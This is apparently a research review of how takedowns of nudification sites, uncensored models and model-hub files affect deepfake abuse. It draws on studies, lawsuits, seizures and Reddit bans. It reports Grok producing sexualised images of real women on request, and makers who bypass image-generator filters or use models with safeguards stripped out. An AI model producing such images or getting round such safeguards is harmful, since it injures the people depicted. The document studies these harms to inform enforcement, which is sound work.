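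The evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal. WYSU cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model, and a user of a crime forum who recommended the automated tool to someone planning scam calls. Lin and colleagues searched three such forums and found 32 listings related to uncensored models. Hadley cites a list of more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI gave practical help, but he doesn't say how many involved a stripped model. Some people surely use these models for crime, but nobody knows how many, or how many would have failed without them.

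### What a before-and-after study would need

A study would have to start with a dated list of what Hugging Face removed, including the files' digital fingerprints. It could then apply Bowers and Johnson's quotient to weekly downloads, with the removed models as A, the remaining uncensored versions and the unaltered base models as B, and ordinary models of similar size and age as C. Hugging Face publishes a model's downloads only for the past month and for the whole period since publication, so researchers would have to save the figures regularly before the removal or get them from the company.

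Download counts would still miss people who already had the model and people who switched to an ordinary model and gave it a cover story. Studying apps would reveal some of this use. Lin and colleagues identified the models behind 65 web apps by checking settings, discussions and network traffic, and found uncensored open models in 52 of them. Repeating this every month would show which models new apps used after a popular one was taken down. Existing apps would be less informative because their operators have their own copies.

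Any effect on harm would take longer to appear. Hadley points out that prosecutions reflect events from months or years earlier, and they cover only the cases that reach a charge. Police and security firms would need to record which model an offender used and where it came from, before and after the removal. They would also need to record cases without AI, because a fall in crimes involving one model would not show that harm had fallen if offenders had gone back to using a search engine.

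## Undressing services and deepfake sites: lawsuits, seizures and lost suppliers

Analytics companies can estimate visits to undressing websites, whereas people can run downloaded models in private. The sites also depend on other businesses for their web addresses, servers, payments, sign-in and advertising. Since 2024, American authorities have shut or blocked about 25 undressing and deepfake sites, but undressing sites as a group still draw tens of millions of visits a month. No one has published usage figures for a closed site and its rivals before and after a takedown, so we don't know how many users moved and how many stopped. There is better evidence of reduced misuse at Grok, whose developer restricted it in January 2026.

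### What an undressing site depends on

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) collected 24 undressing sites for *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* and went through the 20 still online in July 2024 as a customer would, without uploading photos. Their later summary, *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025), puts the average price at $0.64, less than a hundredth of what MrDeepFakes sellers asked for a custom video. The sites typically run modified open models, as the broadcaster KQED reported, so an operator who loses a website still has the model.

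If the company that sold a site's domain (its web address) suspends it, the address stops working. The operator can register another, and many operators already have spares. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers 181 sites that let users sexualise photos of real people. The researchers looked closely at 28 of them and found at least 12 groups of addresses, where each group seemed to have a single operator.

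Losing an address still interrupts many visits. At the ten most popular of the 181 sites, 52.5 percent of visits were direct, mostly from people who typed the address or had saved it. Those people would have to find the site's new address. Another 25 percent came from search engines, and someone who searches for a missing site may use whichever rival appears first.

Most of the sites rely on two companies. Cloudflare, which relays traffic between websites and their visitors to speed it up and block attacks, served 104 of the 181 sites. Another 28 used the hosting company Vercel. But the sites run on standard software that makes them quick to build and to move, so the Institute for Strategic Dialogue expects that suppliers would have to act together and sustain the effort.

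Sign-in is easier to replace. Discord and Apple closed developer accounts linked to undressing sites after WIRED asked about them in 2024, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). Google's sign-in button remained common, appearing on about 60 percent of sites in each of three reviews. It was on 12 of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined, 53 of 85 in a later review by Lakatos and Mantzarlis, *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, and six of ten leading sites in late 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Removing the button would make signing up slightly harder, but a site can ask for an email address instead, and four of Gibson and colleagues' 20 sites let people start generating images without an account.

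Payment companies have more leverage, as Civitai found. Many undressing sites display card company logos, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that card payments often went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for the card companies to recognise what the payments are for. Other sites accept an app's internal currency or recruit people to take payments through personal accounts. These workarounds probably cost the operators money in commissions and lost sales, but there are no figures for how many customers give up at the checkout.

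A new site may not need its own model. Five of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined sold other businesses access to their image generators, and several let the buyer set the prices and add a brand. Closing a site that uses one of these generators leaves the generator running. Investigators could disable several sites at once by closing the generator, but they would first have to work out which sites share one.

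### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 undressing sites, which he described as the most visited in the world. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). That is about 33 million a month.

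By June 2025, ten sites were "offline or no longer accessible in California", according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Some companies that sell and manage domains had helped. One defendant, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again. The city traced owners partly by contacting suppliers, in this case search and payment companies, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*.

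Progress then slowed. In February 2026, Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that 11 of the original sites had shut down. That was one more than eight months earlier. The city had served papers on eight defendants and settled with two of them. Chiu expected default judgments, which courts give against defendants who don't respond, against at least three more. A company that ignores a lawsuit may ignore the judgment too, so the judgment may be useful mainly for persuading suppliers to drop the site. The few settlements and default judgments also leave constitutional questions open. In the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025), legal experts said the litigation might lead to wider First Amendment challenges.

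Eleven of 16 is probably too many to be ordinary turnover. But undressing sites also disappear without a lawsuit. Four of the 24 that Gibson and colleagues found were gone by July 2024, the month before Chiu sued. The two rates cover different periods, so they give only a rough idea of how many of the 11 would have closed anyway.

More importantly, some of the sites counted as "shut down" may have blocked only Californians. UK visitors made about 2 percent of the visits to the ten most popular sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue study. The UK has more people than California, so a site that blocked only California would probably keep nearly all its traffic. There appears to be no public list of which of the 11 sites closed everywhere, blocked one state or came back under another name.

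### Did the visitors move?

Several groups have estimated traffic to undressing sites, but the estimates can't be joined into one series. Kamachee and colleagues cite one by the analysis company Graphika, and 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* gives a count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue.

| Count | Period | Sites | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
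| Graphika | September 2023 | 34 providers | 24 million unique visitors |
| San Francisco | January to June 2024 | 16 | About 33 million visits |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, earlier count | Published in 2025 | 31 | 21 million visits |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 leading sites | Over 10 million visits |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, top ten | December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 | About 54 million visits |
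| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, all sites | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40 million unique visitors |

Each row counts visits to a different set of sites, so the differences between rows don't reliably show how traffic changed. It is unlikely that San Francisco cut traffic by two-thirds, as the second and fourth rows might suggest, or that traffic then grew fivefold in a few months, as the fourth and fifth might suggest. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue included face-swap tools and general image and video editors without safeguards, so some of its 54 million visits had nothing to do with undressing anyone. The other counts used narrower lists.

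Indicator's count is the most useful because it compares the same ten sites over time. Monthly visits to them rose by 4 percent, or roughly 400,000 on a total of about 10 million, in the six months to October 2025. Chiu announced ten closures during that period. If the closed sites had still been getting anything like their 2024 traffic, and most of their users had moved to the ten sites Indicator tracked, the rise should have been much larger. The figure is therefore evidence against a sudden, large move to the leading sites. But some sites had closed earlier, so their users could already have been in the baseline, and other users may have chosen smaller sites or Telegram bots.

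One site also grew far more than the small total gain suggests. Its main address received 1.98 million visits in October, more than double its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. The site gained about a million visits, more than the ten gained together, so the other nine must have lost around 600,000 between them. Visitors may have moved between brands for reasons unrelated to enforcement, such as price or advertising. Someone tracking only the growing site could mistake its gain for growth in the whole market.

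Some evidence also suggests that users look for sites that have closed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* found that apparently automated advertisements often used the names of popular tools that no longer existed, to catch people searching for them. Advertisers would have little reason to do this if everyone gave up when a tool disappeared. The advertising doesn't show how many people searched, or how many of them became customers elsewhere.

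### Suing the advertisers

In June 2025, Meta sued a Hong Kong company to stop it advertising undressing apps on Facebook and Instagram. Indicator found at least 9,156 ads for 11 undressing tools on Meta's platforms from 10 September, bringing its total for 2025 to more than 25,000. Even if spread over the rest of the year, the later ads averaged about 570 a week, compared with roughly 440 a week earlier in 2025. The comparison depends on how hard the reporters searched, but there is no sign in these counts that the suit deterred other advertisers.

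Paid ads are only one way to promote these sites. Gibson and colleagues found that many sites pay commission to people who send them customers, in some cases up to half the revenue. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes a network of about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated or fake, that had operated since April 2025. When a platform removes an ad, the operator loses one of several sources of visitors.

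Display ads accounted for only 2.7 percent of visits to the ten most popular sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue study, and social media for another 3.6 percent. These figures may understate the effect of advertising, because a person who discovers a site through an ad may return to it directly for months, and only the first visit would be recorded as coming from the ad. Cutting off advertising could therefore have a small effect at first and a larger one later, mostly by reducing the number of new users.

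App stores are another source of new users. In March 2026, the institute's researchers could easily find undressing apps in Apple's and Google's stores, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. The stores had apparently acted, though apps with less obvious names might have remained available.

### Seizing the domains

The US Justice Department targeted sites that publish deepfakes rather than those that make them. In June 2026 it obtained warrants to redirect two domains to a law-enforcement notice. Prosecutors called this the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). French investigators had counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, along with 200,000 user accounts and four million views a month.

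Views at the two addresses presumably fell to zero, since visitors now see only the notice. Seizing a domain doesn't delete the files behind it, and someone with a copy could publish them at a new address. But French police also arrested a man in Nice whom they accused of being an administrator. An arrest should make a comeback much less likely than the loss of a domain alone, because it removes someone who knows how to run the site and deters the others. Some or all of the four million monthly views may have moved to rival sites, but nobody appears to have published those sites' traffic from before and after the seizure.

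The collection also left traces. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), an audit of politicians in the European Union, found that 47 records from a seized deepfake domain still appeared in Google results more than a month later. Shultz calls this a controlled test, but it has no control. Links to the seized domain now lead to the seizure notice, so the records are not working copies. They can still hurt a politician whose name appears next to a description of pornography. A search engine could remove that harm, which remains after a seizure.

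In September, Manhattan's district attorney seized another 12 sites, which had videos of about 1,200 people. In *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA*, Bradbury (2026) calls this the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfake sites. That must refer to the number of sites, since the June case involved more than ten times as many people.

### The suppliers that deepfake sites share

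Seizures need warrants and, often, police in several countries. Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale looked for a quicker route in *The Backbone of Abuse*, a study of the companies that keep deepfake sites running. According to Cole (2026), *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, they gathered 400 web addresses through keyword searches and Google Alerts in February and March 2026. They found AI-made NCII on 88 sites, 38 of them dedicated to it. Of the 312 addresses they rejected, 11 redirected to a site already counted, another sign that operators keep spare addresses.

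The researchers then used web-analysis tools to identify each site's suppliers. Novaknown gives the counts for the 38 dedicated sites. Most totals differ from 38 because the tools could find several suppliers of the same service at one site, or none.

| Service | Most common supplier | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Directing a typed address to the site | Cloudflare | 34 of 39 |
| Hosting | Cloudflare | 33 of 43 |
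| Delivering pages to visitors | Cloudflare | 34 of 54 |
| Security certificates | Google | 31 of 38 sites |
| Advertising | Google | 20 of 40 |
| Publishing software | WordPress | 24 of 27 |
| Domain registration | Namecheap | 13 of 38 sites |
| Email | Proton Mail | 6 of 19 |

Cloudflare is a plausible point of control because most of the dedicated sites would have to find a replacement on the same day if it dropped all its customers on this list. In the first half of 2025, the company reported 1,475 terminations involving child sexual abuse material, but no voluntary terminations of domains in a separate category.

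The study doesn't show what the sites do after losing a supplier, because it records only which suppliers they used at one time. Cloudflare is common among these sites partly because it is common everywhere, and its popularity doesn't mean they need it. It often relays pages from someone else's server, so analysis tools can mistake it for the host. If Cloudflare dropped a site, the files would still be on that server. The site would be slower and easier to attack until its operator found a substitute, and people who want to complain might be able to identify the real host.

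Some of the other suppliers have even less control. WordPress told 404 Media that its software is open source and that it can't control the sites that use it. GitHub similarly can't recall code that people have downloaded. Farid replied to WordPress that a related company, which runs WordPress.com, does host websites. Google could refuse to issue certificates, but other organisations issue them free. Refusing to place ads would hurt the sites more, because they would lose income. Google says it already prohibits such ads and can't investigate without the names of the sites. Researchers who withhold those names from the public could still give them to suppliers in private.

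MrDeepFakes shows that losing a critical supplier can permanently close a large site, but it is one case, and its operators may have had other reasons to quit. A proper test would need suppliers to drop only some sites, or to drop them at different times, while someone recorded how long each stayed offline and where its visitors went. The 2026 seizures allow a rougher test. If all 14 seized domains were among the 38 dedicated sites, prosecutors have removed more than a third of them. Morgan and her colleagues could repeat their search to see whether the total has recovered.

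### Grok as a comparison

Operators of undressing sites have little reason to restrict them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 14 companies behind the sites it studied, and none was registered solely in a country with transparent ownership rules. Grok's developer, xAI, has a known owner, runs the model on its own servers and has much more to lose. Its parent company, SpaceX, told potential investors in May 2026 that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

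At the peak in January, users posted requests under women's photos on X, and Grok publicly replied with the altered pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made three million sexualised images. xAI added safeguards against undressing edits on 14 January, five days after it limited the feature to paying users.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts from November 2025 to 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Most of the rest date from the end of December to 11 January, so requests had already peaked when xAI added the safeguards. The payment rule may have contributed to the decline, but news coverage peaked at about the same time, and people may have lost interest. The continued fall from February to March is consistent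 with users learning that the requests no longer worked.

Requests also don't measure what Grok produced. The institute's researchers thought Grok seemed to have stopped making the pictures people asked for in these posts, although images from December were still on X in late March. Researchers who spoke to WIRED also thought the new filters had reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums complained about the restrictions, as IBTimes UK reported in June. This is fairly good evidence of a large reduction on X, even without a count of images to compare with the January estimate.

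Other abuse continued despite the restrictions. Among hundreds of public links on Grok's website, WIRED found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, including a member of Congress. Some had appeared on X only days before. When WIRED tried the problematic prompts on other chatbots, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them, while Gemini refused one and complied with another. xAI removed the material after WIRED asked about it. Canada's privacy commissioner investigated the January images and concluded that xAI had not demonstrated that its safeguards worked. xAI presumably has the records to show whether they do, since every request passes through its servers.

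People blocked by Grok's restrictions could have gone to an undressing site instead. The ten most popular sites in the institute's study received 161 million visits from December to February, which covers weeks before and after the restrictions began. Splitting that total by week could show whether visits jumped after 14 January.

Those sites would not have reproduced what happened on X even if every user had moved to them. The institute found that many people wanted to humiliate a woman in public as well as see a fake nude of her, and Grok let them do both by posting the image in a reply under her own photo. Someone who uses an undressing site has to post the image themselves, from an account that X can suspend.

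## What the cases share, where they differ, and how they compare with other online takedowns

The seven cases differ in what disappeared, who removed it, and how carefully anyone checked what happened next.

| Case | What went, and who removed it | Warning | What came back | Outcome measured | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrDeepFakes, 2025 | A forum and video site; its operators closed it after a supplier withdrew | None known | Not the site, but posting rose on other sites | Use (posts elsewhere) | Good that posting didn't collapse, weak that the closure moved it |
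| GitHub, 2019–2024 | Copies of DeepNude and some projects that promoted abuse; GitHub | Three days in one known case | DeepNude code, within about a week | Availability | Good on copies, none on use |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 and 2024 | Sexual training images; Stability AI. Version 1.5; Runway | None known | Version 1.x never left, and a copy of 1.5 was up within nine days | Availability, some downloads | Fair on the filtered version, weak on total use |
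| Civitai, 2025 | At least 50,000 models of real people; Civitai, under pressure from payment companies | A few days | About 5,000 models, within two months | Availability | Good on files, none on images |
| Hugging Face image tools, 2025–2026 | Some models that journalists had reported; Hugging Face | None known | Similar models were up a year later | Availability | Weak, with no full counts |
| Uncensored language models, 2022 and 2026 | GPT-4chan and a cyberattack model; Hugging Face | Days of public criticism in the first case | Copies of the first; the second had close substitutes | Availability | Weak |
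| Undressing and deepfake sites, 2024–2026 | About 25 sites; courts, prosecutors and suppliers | Months for the sites San Francisco sued | Unknown | Use (visits to rivals) | Weak, but fairly good for Grok's restrictions on X |

Nobody measured harm in any of these cases, and in most of them researchers or journalists counted only files.

Five conditions probably explain much of the difference between cases in what came back after a takedown: whether people can keep a copy, how much warning they get, how close the nearest substitute is, whether they lose search and help from other users, and whether other hosts act too. Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, but studies of other online takedowns give some evidence on them.

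### Files and services

A host can switch off an app for everyone, but it can't disable a file that people have downloaded. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, give some idea of how durable these files are. For 41 days in early 2026, they followed the 4chan board where people request sexual images and collected the links to models posted there. Almost all the sexual models were on a single archive. Of the models shared from it, 63 percent had disappeared at least once from the hub that first hosted them, nearly always Civitai or Hugging Face.

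Cui and colleagues counted only models with working links, so the 63 percent is not a survival rate. It could be the same whether the archive had saved most of the deleted models or one in a thousand. The count after Civitai's ban is a better guide to how many survive.

Services can come back too. Attack-for-hire services, which customers pay to flood a website with traffic until it stops working, are a useful comparison because their operators have to run servers and take payments, much as undressing sites do. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite Vu and colleagues (2025) on cybercriminal services, along with studies of extremist sites and dark-web marketplaces, as further cases where activity survived a takedown.

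Still, reopening a service is much harder than keeping a downloaded file. To test how much this difference matters, a host could remove a model first and the apps built on it a few months later. If copies are the main reason takedowns fail, use should fall much more after the apps are removed than after the model is.

### Bans within one site

In 2015, Reddit banned several forums for harassment, including one for mocking fat people and one for racist abuse of Black people. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can’t Stay Here*, followed 22,211 members of the first forum and 3,347 of the second. They matched each member with someone who used similar forums that stayed open, and whose account had a similar age, score and number of posts.

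After the ban, 21 percent of the fat-shaming forum's members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10 percent of matched users. For the racist forum, the figures were 19 and 16 percent. Members who kept posting did so about as much as matched users, but they used far less hateful language.

The researchers measured this with lists of words typical of the two forums. Before the ban, members had used these words much more often than their matches had. On a list limited to clearly hateful terms, the gap between members and matches shrank by 91 percent for the first forum and 81 percent for the second. On a longer list that also included the forums' slang and favourite topics, it shrank by 82 percent for the first and 59 percent for the second. The paper's headline figure, a drop of at least 80 percent, therefore depends partly on the choice of list.

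Some members tried to regroup in new forums, but Reddit banned some of these and the rest died out within weeks. Others moved to existing forums, where hateful language didn't rise significantly.

This is strong evidence that the ban worked on Reddit, but the data cover only Reddit, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that members who stopped posting there may have carried on elsewhere. Reddit imposed a larger ban in June 2020, closing thousands of hateful forums at once but leaving their users' accounts open. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, analysed nearly all the comments on the site and concluded that such bans can reduce hate speech without making people less active.

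Reddit controlled every forum that members could join without leaving the site, so it could close each replacement. Most hosts in the seven cases lacked this advantage, and no company has such control over a file that any host can carry. Hugging Face does have similar control over its own apps and over accounts that keep uploading abusive models, although its enforcement has been patchy.

### Communities that moved to their own sites

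Before co-writing the study of deepfake posting after MrDeepFakes closed, Manoel Horta Ribeiro studied communities that left a site altogether. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), he, Jhaver and colleagues followed two groups that set up their own websites when Reddit shut them out. r/The_Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate.

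The researchers compared the 120 days before Reddit acted with the 120 days after. They left out the 15 days on either side, when activity was erratic, and fitted a straight line to each period:

y = α₀ + β₀t + αi + βit

Here y is a daily count, such as posts, and t is the number of days since Reddit acted. The value of i is 0 before that day and 1 after it, so α is the immediate change in y and β is the change in its trend.

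Daily posts fell by 14,416 in the Trump community, or 55 percent of its earlier average, and by 2,651 in the incel community, or 73 percent. The number of people posting each day fell by 65 percent of its earlier average in the Trump community and 116 percent in the incel community. The incel figure can exceed 100 percent because r/Incels had been growing and was well above its average by the time of the ban.

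The paper's totals for the two periods look different:

| | Before, on Reddit | After, on their own site | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump community: people who posted | 80,002 | 38,510 | −52% |
| Trump community: posts | 2,954,705 | 2,670,797 | −10% |
| Incel community: people who posted | 18,088 | 2,270 | −87% |
| Incel community: posts | 358,053 | 410,903 | +15% |

The new incel site had an eighth as many people posting as r/Incels, but more posts. The fitted lines still show a large drop because they assume that r/Incels would have kept growing if Reddit had left it alone. That is reasonable, but the same kind of assumption makes the deepfake forums hard to interpret. The Trump site's total also includes a surge in late May 2020, after the killing of George Floyd.

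The new sites mainly kept the heaviest posters. The researchers used usernames to match some people's accounts on Reddit and the new sites. Those people had written an average of 127 posts each in Reddit's Trump forum, compared with 37 for all its users, and 320 in the incel forum, compared with 20. They typically posted less after the move than before it.

This is fairly good evidence that the inconvenience of moving drives away casual members but not committed ones. A researcher who counted only posts would have missed most of the change at the incel site. The study of the three deepfake sites relies mainly on posts, so it could have missed a similar change.

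The two communities also offer a rough test of whether advance warning helps a group move elsewhere. After Reddit restricted r/The_Donald's visibility in June 2019, the forum's moderators built a backup site in response and advertised it on the forum until Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. The incel forum had about two weeks between a similar restriction and its ban. The Trump community's new site had 48 percent as many people posting as the old forum, while the incel site had 13 percent. The groups differed in many other ways, but the result fits what happened at Civitai, where archivists had only a few days and couldn't save most of the models.

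A community that shrinks can also become more hostile. Among posts about the Trump community's usual targets, such as Democrats and leftists, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points after the move, a 42 percent increase, and then slowly declined. The incel community showed no significant change.

Something similar could happen with deepfakes if people move from MrDeepFakes to a place with fewer rules, such as 4chan's request board. Cui and colleagues classed 56 percent of the sexual deepfakes on that board as showing non-celebrities, but they can't say whether any of the makers came from MrDeepFakes.

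### Paid markets and close substitutes

In March 2018, the US Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking known as FOSTA and SESTA. Within about two weeks, Craigslist removed its personal ads, and the Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertising. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) compared cities where people had relied heavily on the two sites with cities where they hadn't. If the closures had reduced prostitution or violence, the drop should have been larger in the first group.

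Zeng and colleagues found no effect on any outcome they measured, including arrests for prostitution and violence against women. Most advertisers and customers had quickly moved to other sites, often abroad. The number of ads recovered but was spread across more sites, according to the summary of the findings in law professor Eric Goldman's *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (2022).

Of the takedowns compared here, this one has the evidence that comes closest to measuring harm, though arrests also depend on what the police choose to pursue. It resembles the closure of undressing sites more than the removal of models, because advertisers and undressing sites both depend on paying customers and can use companies abroad. The people who made Civitai's models of real people had much less money at stake. If suppliers move to keep their income, more of Civitai's uploaders should have given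 up, but nobody has tracked them to find out.

The sex ads could move because other sites accepted them, whereas Civitai's uploaders lost Tensor.Art as an alternative at about the same time. That may be one reason so few of the models had reappeared by July 2025, although the short notice could also explain it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing bans that one hub imposed alone with bans that several imposed together, provided uploaders got similar notice.

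The quality of a substitute depends on whom the user wants to depict. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to guess which model had made each fully synthetic image on the request board. The detector identified SDXL as the source of 36 percent of the images of celebrities and 18 percent of the others. The researchers attribute the difference to the many SDXL adapters made to depict particular celebrities.

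For video, Wan was used to make 61 percent of the celebrity fakes and 71 percent of the others, because it can animate a single photograph without an adapter. The detector is sometimes wrong, but the pattern suggests that a ban on models of real people hinders fakes of celebrities more than those of other people.

### Losing search and help

Online piracy is the best comparison for a takedown that leaves files in place but makes them harder to find. Kamachee and colleagues cite the review that credits removing search links with an 11 to 14 percent rise in legal sales. They also cite Danaher (2017), who found that people turn to legal sources when search engines rank piracy sites lower.

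The copies of Civitai's models on Hugging Face were similarly hard to find because their uninformative names kept them out of ordinary searches. But someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, while a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful version. A person who can't find one might settle for ordinary pornography or search harder. The piracy figure therefore supports the idea that search matters, but it can't be used to predict how much misuse would fall if models were harder to find. Researchers also have sales records for films but no comparable data for fake nudes.

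When a forum is lost, its users lose help as well as files, and the loss of help should matter most to beginners. The communities that left Reddit had trouble recruiting. The daily number of newcomers fell by about 30 percent of its earlier average in the Trump community, and by even more in the incel community, which had been growing.

MrDeepFakes fits this pattern less well, because other sites gained new contributors after it closed. Simpler tools may explain this, since losing help probably matters more when software is still hard to use.

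### Casual users and skilled suppliers

Kamachee and colleagues argue that friction does more than make casual users give up. They say partial measures add up by reducing the sexual content people make by accident, keeping abusive uses from seeming normal, and making it easier for the law to single out people who deliberately defeat a safeguard.

They also argue that early choices have lasting effects. A cleaned-up version of the dataset behind the first Stable Diffusion models came out in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the original. This example supports care before a release more than removal afterwards.

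The part about young people has some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that schools have reported students using undressing apps to make and share fake pornography of their classmates, most of them girls. But no study has followed such users after an app closed, so it is unclear how many gave up rather than quickly finding another app.

The main reply to the friction argument is that casual users don't need skill if one skilled person can supply many of them. The request board on 4chan is a good place to test this because people who can't make fakes go there to ask people who can. Cui and colleagues found 24,105 sexual fakes there in 41 days. Of these, 4,981 (21 percent) came from 61 makers who posted under a name and had each supplied at least five. The busiest supplied 780, about 19 a day. About 91 percent of all posts on the board were anonymous, so the number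 of people who made the rest of the fakes is unknown.

Even so, most requests seem to have gone unanswered. Cui and colleagues found a matching reply for 22.6 percent of 16,876 requests. The true share is probably higher, because the face-matching software missed unclear pictures and makers could send results privately. But if the 22.6 percent figure is roughly right, the skilled makers on this board fell far short of replacing undressing apps, which answer almost every request.

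The makers also seem to have encouraged requests. The five threads with the most requests all belonged to named makers, and requests peaked when the busiest of them opened a new thread. If that maker had stopped, some people might not have asked at all. The timing doesn't prove that makers encouraged requests, since a maker may open threads when the board is already busy.

Filling requests by hand takes a maker's time for every picture, while publishing a model takes the same effort however many people download it. So the reply is much stronger when skilled people can publish files or run apps than when they have to answer requests one by one. Taking down a hub's models could still shift some supply to requests filled by hand, which is slower, even if every skilled maker carried on.

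The number of people asking hadn't obviously fallen. The board received about 13,700 posts a week during Cui and colleagues' study, compared with an average of about 10,300 during Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's, which covered the 48 weeks to September 2025. The two teams collected their data differently, so the comparison is rough. A rise might suggest that friction wasn't deterring people, but takedowns could also have contributed to it if people who lost an app went to the board for help.

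### What is known about the makers

For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual images or text with AI. They recruited mostly from an online community that forbade NCII, yet three participants disclosed that they had made it. Eleven had coded before and eight worked in technology, but only three had formal training in AI. Sixteen made images by combining models, adapters and other software themselves.

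One of the three, P24, wanted an adapter of a celebrity, found that nobody had published one, and trained it. P24 then posted it on a public forum. This matches the prediction in the reply to the friction argument, because one person made the missing adapter and everyone else could download it. Another, P25, trained an adapter of a stranger for a paying client, who supplied a folder of photographs. P25 never asked what the client did with the adapter.

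Skilled people can supply many others, but some refused such work. The developer of a tool for generating sexual images told the researchers that users asked for an undressing feature more than anything else, and that he always said no. Another maker turned down several paid requests for NCII, including one for sexual images of the client's relative.

Casual users can also become skilled. A moderator of a large community said one of three groups of members knew "absolutely nothing" and had come to learn. More experienced members taught them. On 4chan, 17 of the 61 named makers gave advice on hardware, prompts or training adapters. A takedown that leaves these communities intact may deter beginners only until someone teaches them.

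Added difficulty can attract people who enjoy a technical challenge. Some of Mink and colleagues' participants became interested in AI sexual content after a chatbot's filter blocked them. One participant, who finds ways around filters, said he worked on whichever model people were having the most trouble with. The interviews suggest that added difficulty affects people differently, but most of these participants were making lawful material, and the interviews can't show how often a restriction creates a new offender.

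Mink and colleagues expect removing undressing tools to work less well on people with their participants' skills than on people who depend entirely on such tools. This is plausible, but their sample leans towards enthusiasts, some of whom spent hours a day on the hobby, so it can't show what share of NCII comes from skilled makers. Only three participants said they had made NCII, too few to represent those who make it, and others may have made it without saying so.

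The three also relied on other companies more than the argument about skilled makers would lead you to expect. P24 could train adapters but also used undressing apps, and ran the more complicated software on rented computers. The third, P07, bypassed the safeguards of commercial image generators. Only P25 worked mainly on a home computer, where no host could intervene. Skilled people also use easier tools when they can, so closing an app or a rented service slows them down somewhat, even if it doesn't stop them.

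## What the evidence means for rules on modified open models

Companies made most of the takedowns in these cases, acting on their own policies, on complaints or under pressure from payment firms. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, found that hubs were setting their own rules because neither platform law nor AI law clearly applied to them. They also explain that models are hard to moderate because a model can reproduce parts of its training data, and so in a sense contains content, but is also a tool with many possible uses. A moderator can look at a picture that someone has complained about, but when the complaint is about a model, the abusive picture may not exist until a user makes it on a computer that the hub can't see.

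Legislators have since filled some of this gap. By December 2026, laws covered images, undressing tools, model files and developers, but they varied widely between jurisdictions.

### What the laws cover

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a fake intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher intends harm or causes it. The fake has to look authentic to a reasonable person, and the offence doesn't cover matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is under 18. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime, but the Act doesn't prohibit making one and keeping it private.

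Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. It applies to public websites and apps that mainly carry material from users, and to those that regularly publish NCII. A model hub could well qualify. But the duty covers an "intimate visual depiction", and Congress did not mention model files, which contain numbers rather than pictures. A woman can therefore probably make a hub remove a sexual image of her posted as a sample, but not the model that produced it.

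State laws rarely go further. Ding and colleagues read 63 of them, from 44 states, and found that only five explicitly regulated technology companies. Two of those five, in California and New York, deal with reporting or removing images.

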